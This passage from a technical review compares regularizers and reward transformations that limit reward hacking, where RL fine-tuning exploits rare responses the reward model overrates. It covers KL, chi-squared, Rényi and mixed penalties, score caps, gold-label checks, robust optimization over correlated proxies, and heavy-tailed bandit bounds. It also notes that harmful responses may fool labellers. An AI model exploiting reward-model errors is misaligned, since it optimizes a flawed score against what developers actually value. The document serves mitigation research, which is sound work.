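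w + γ log w = (U − c) / β

for some constant c. When w is far below γ, the logarithm changes faster than w does, so w grows exponentially with the score. When w is far above γ, it grows linearly. The value of γ therefore sets how much likelier a response can become before the policy stops taking further increases in its score at face value.

We can compare these options in the break-even example by tuning each to 0.977 nats on the Gaussian scores and then adding the overrated response at B = 10.

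| Penalty | Loss of true gain on Gaussian scores | Share of output going to the overrated response |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0 | 31% |
| Mixed, γ = 10 | 1.2% | 0.013% |
| Rényi, order 1.25 | 2% | 0.06% |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 5% | 0.010% |
| Mixed, γ = 1 | 5.5% | 0.004% |
| Chi-squared | 10% | 0.0025% |
| Rényi, order 3 | 16% | 0.001% |
| Plain threshold | 28% | 0.0003% |

A small move from KL toward chi-squared provides most of the protection. The mixed penalty with γ = 10 cuts the overrated response's share by a factor of more than 2,000 and gives up about an eighth as much true gain as chi-squared does. Switching from this mixed penalty to pure chi-squared lowers the share by another 0.01 percentage points but loses 9 percent of the gain, which is worthwhile only if the response is disastrous.

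The options differ more when B is larger. The penalty of order 1.25, with its fourth-power weights, becomes worse than chi-squared at a B of about 40. The mixed penalty with γ = 10 has weights that are eventually linear, so it remains better than chi-squared until B is in the thousands. The penalty of order 1.25 also needs a lighter tail. Zhang and colleagues require a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), here the fifth, so a power-law score of index 4 has an optimum under chi-squared but not under the penalty of order 1.25.

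There is little training evidence for orders between KL and chi-squared. Zhang and colleagues tested only whole-number orders, which excludes this range. At order 10, the weights grow only like the ninth root of the score, which is close to a plain threshold. Most of the χPO training runs used order 1.25, but they did not include a comparison at equal KL divergence.

Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for every γ in (0, 1], where the exponential part covers mainly responses that the policy makes less likely. Their theorem doesn't include γ = 10, but the three-term argument for a plain chi-squared penalty extends to it. A KL term can only reduce the overoptimization term, and it adds at most γβ log C to the bias. For a comparison policy with C = 100 and γ = 10, that is at most 46β on top of the 49.5β from the chi-squared part, so the bias at most roughly doubles.

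When rewards range from 0 to R, the mixed penalty also limits how much likelier any response can become. Huang and colleagues show that w is at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. Under KL, the limit is about exp(R/β). If R/β = 10, the limits are about 11 and 22,000, ignoring the constant factor.

### Changing the reward instead of the penalty

A developer can get the same policies while keeping the KL penalty. Linear reweighting sets w proportional to U − t, which equals exp(log(U − t)), so it gives exactly the policy that exponential tilting produces with reward log(U − t) and β = 1. More generally, a Rényi penalty of order α gives the same policy as a KL penalty with coefficient α − 1 and reward log(U − t). Choosing a divergence therefore amounts to choosing how strongly to compress high scores.

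This makes simpler kinds of compression worth considering. If the developer keeps the original tilted policy but caps scores at four standard deviations above the mean, the overrated response becomes at most 101 times likelier and makes up 0.01 percent of the output, whatever its B. On Gaussian scores, the cap reduces the true gain by about 0.02 percent at equal KL divergence, because the tilted policy rarely produces anything above the cap. In this example, a capped reward with a KL penalty protects against overrated responses better than chi-squared regularization does.

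The cap has two weaknesses. First, if more than about one in a thousand responses are overrated, a factor of 101 is enough for them to fill a tenth of the output, and linear reweighting does better. However, errors that common would show up in a sample of a few thousand responses. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the cap, like any clipping, gives up the very best responses when true value has a long tail.

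The threshold t depends on the distribution of scores for each prompt. Optimizing with a chi-squared penalty sets t automatically, while a developer who transforms the reward has to estimate it first. Using a cap also requires estimating the mean and spread of each prompt's scores.

### Using labels to choose

Gold labels can settle some of this uncertainty, and they are most informative on the optimized policy's output. The overrated response is too rare to show up in a typical reference sample, but tilting makes it more common. At the break-even point, where the error is just large enough to erase tilting's advantage, the response makes up about 10 percent of the tilted policy's output, so 30 labelled responses would include it 96 percent of the time.

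A developer could train with a KL penalty, label a sample of the output, and switch to a more cautious penalty if the labels reveal bad responses. But a harmful response can be too rare to find with a small sample. If its true value is a hundred standard deviations below average, the KL penalty loses its advantage once the response makes up 0.1 percent of the output. At that rate, the developer needs about 3,000 labels for a 95 percent chance of finding it. The labellers must also recognize the error, which is doubtful if the response fools the reward model by looking convincing.

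Early stopping instead uses labels to track true value as optimization gets stronger, and keeps the best policy. It avoids the collapse but can't reach the value that lies beyond it. With the overrated response at B = 10, the best tilted policy within any realistic range of β gains 1.115h, at β = 0.81. Linear reweighting gains 1.253h with its threshold at zero and 3.47h with its threshold at three standard deviations, where the overrated response makes up 1.8 percent of the output. The break-even therefore also depends on how large a gain the developer wants. Tilting carries little risk from this response when the target is half a standard deviation, but not when it is three.

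### Optimizing against every correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies the minimax rule to the setting of Laidlaw and colleagues. The developer assumes only that true value has a correlation r with the score under the reference model. The method then maximizes the worst-case true value over all rewards with that correlation.

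Measure score and true value in standard deviations from their means. Let g be the proxy gain and c the chi-squared divergence. The worst-case true gain is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(c − g²)

To see why, we can write true value as rU plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder N that is uncorrelated with the score. The density ratio likewise splits into 1 + gU and a part with variance c − g² that is uncorrelated with the score. Only this second part can covary with N, and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the covariance. Some N attains the bound, so no better guarantee is possible from the correlation r alone.

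The result improves on the guarantee in the earlier theorem. The table shows both for linear reweighting on Gaussian data with r = 0.6.

| Rise in score | Actual true gain | Certified by Laidlaw and colleagues | Certified by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Linear reweighting minimizes c for a given g, so it also has the highest worst-case value. When the developer can choose any policy for a single response, robust optimization therefore still selects linear reweighting and changes only how strongly to apply it. In the Gaussian example, it stops when the score has risen by 0.78 standard deviations, compared with 0.90 under the earlier objective, and guarantees a higher worst-case value.

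Liu and colleagues tested the method in the four simulated environments and the chatbot task from the earlier study. The table gives average true reward over five seeds, with glucose rewards in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Chi-squared method of Laidlaw and colleagues | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
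| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The robust method gained between a quarter and a third less than the older method in traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot task, and slightly more in glucose. In the pandemic simulation, only the robust method improved on the reference policy. Its worst-case rewards were much better, at −0.10 standard deviations for the chatbot compared with −1.84 for the older method. This is unsurprising, because the robust method optimizes worst-case reward. The comparison of true rewards favours the older method, because its coefficient was the one that gave the best true reward, whereas Liu and colleagues chose r by worst-case reward alone.

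That way of choosing r is usable in practice, but it can miss a better value. In the glucose simulation it led to r = 0.9, while r = 0.8 would have improved on the reference policy by about 1.5 times as much. Performance also depends heavily on r. Of nine values, only two beat the reference policy in traffic, three in each of the pandemic and glucose simulations, and five in tomatoes.

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from gold labels and using the lower end of its confidence interval. For an observed correlation of 0.6, Fisher's standard method gives an interval of 0.46 to 0.71 with 100 labels and 0.56 to 0.64 with 1,000. Estimating r is much easier than estimating a tail, and the overrated response at B = 10 hardly affects r, since that response adds only 0.0001 to the variance of the score. But if the reward model scored one in every million responses 2,000 standard deviations above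 the rest, the true correlation would fall from 0.6 to about 0.27, and a sample of 1,000 labels would almost certainly not include such a response.

They also propose a minimax-regret version, which would compare a policy with the best one for each possible r and minimize the largest shortfall. It would avoid committing to a single pessimistic value, but they haven't tested it.

### What it costs not to know the tail

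Ideally, an algorithm would learn the error tail as it runs and adjust its penalty to match. Zhang and colleagues call estimating the Rényi order adaptively "an important next step", and their experiments fix it in advance. The closest theory comes from *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees a random reward each time. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm.

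When rewards are heavy-tailed, the standard bandit algorithms require an exponent ε between 0 and 1 and a bound u on the average of |reward|^(1 + ε). Finite variance corresponds to ε = 1. *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) proves that, without further assumptions, an algorithm that lacks either number can't match the regret of one that has both.

In *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, Genalti and Metelli (2026) show that with finite variance and a known bound, regret over T rounds grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If the bound is unknown, the best possible guarantee grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, these rates give regret of about 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. If ε is also unknown, a single algorithm can still have regret that grows more slowly than T for each fixed ε, but no algorithm can guarantee this uniformly over all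 values of ε.

The reason resembles the developer's problem. An arm that has given low rewards so far may be a poor arm, or it may occasionally give an enormous reward that hasn't appeared yet. Trying it more often reduces the risk of missing that reward but wastes rounds if the arm is poor. Genalti and Metelli show that these two goals, finding rare rewards and avoiding wasted rounds, conflict. With finite variance, an algorithm that guarantees regret of order T^(2/3) on the hardest problems must have about the same growth on easy ones. Weakening the guarantee to T^(3/4) allows regret of order √T on easy problems.

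The analogy is imperfect because a bandit learner sees true rewards, whereas a developer sees only scores. A rare large reward is always good for the learner, whose risk is missing it, but a rare high score may be an error. Not knowing the tail ought to be at least as harmful to the developer as to the learner, though these theorems don't prove it.

Under some assumptions, an algorithm can adapt to an unknown tail with little extra regret. *Adaptive Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Heavy-Tailed Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) presents one that matches the known-tail rate in an adversarial setting. This doesn't contradict the negative results, because such algorithms rely on an assumption about the direction of the best arm's tail. The general condition, given in *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026), is that any set of rewards with a small total probability p adds at most a constant times √(p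 × variance of the remaining rewards) to the best arm's mean. A sample of about 1/p rewards may miss that set, but the part of the mean it misses is then no larger than the uncertainty a learner would already expect from a sample of that size. If the condition holds, adaptation increases regret only by constant factors; otherwise, regret grows like a power of T instead of its logarithm.

We can apply the same test to the overrated response. With p equal to one in a million, it adds B/1,000,000 to the average score, and the condition allows up to a/1,000. Even with a = 1, B can be as high as 1,000. Tilting fails at a B of about 9, so it needs far thinner tails than the condition requires. Linear reweighting fails at a B roughly on the scale of the condition's limit. With h = 0.5, it loses its entire true gain at a B of about 500 if the response is as bad as its score is good.

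Do and Nguyen's algorithm still needs the constant a, and the largest p that the condition covers, as inputs. They prove that without such inputs, no algorithm can keep regret logarithmic on every problem where the condition holds for some pair of values.
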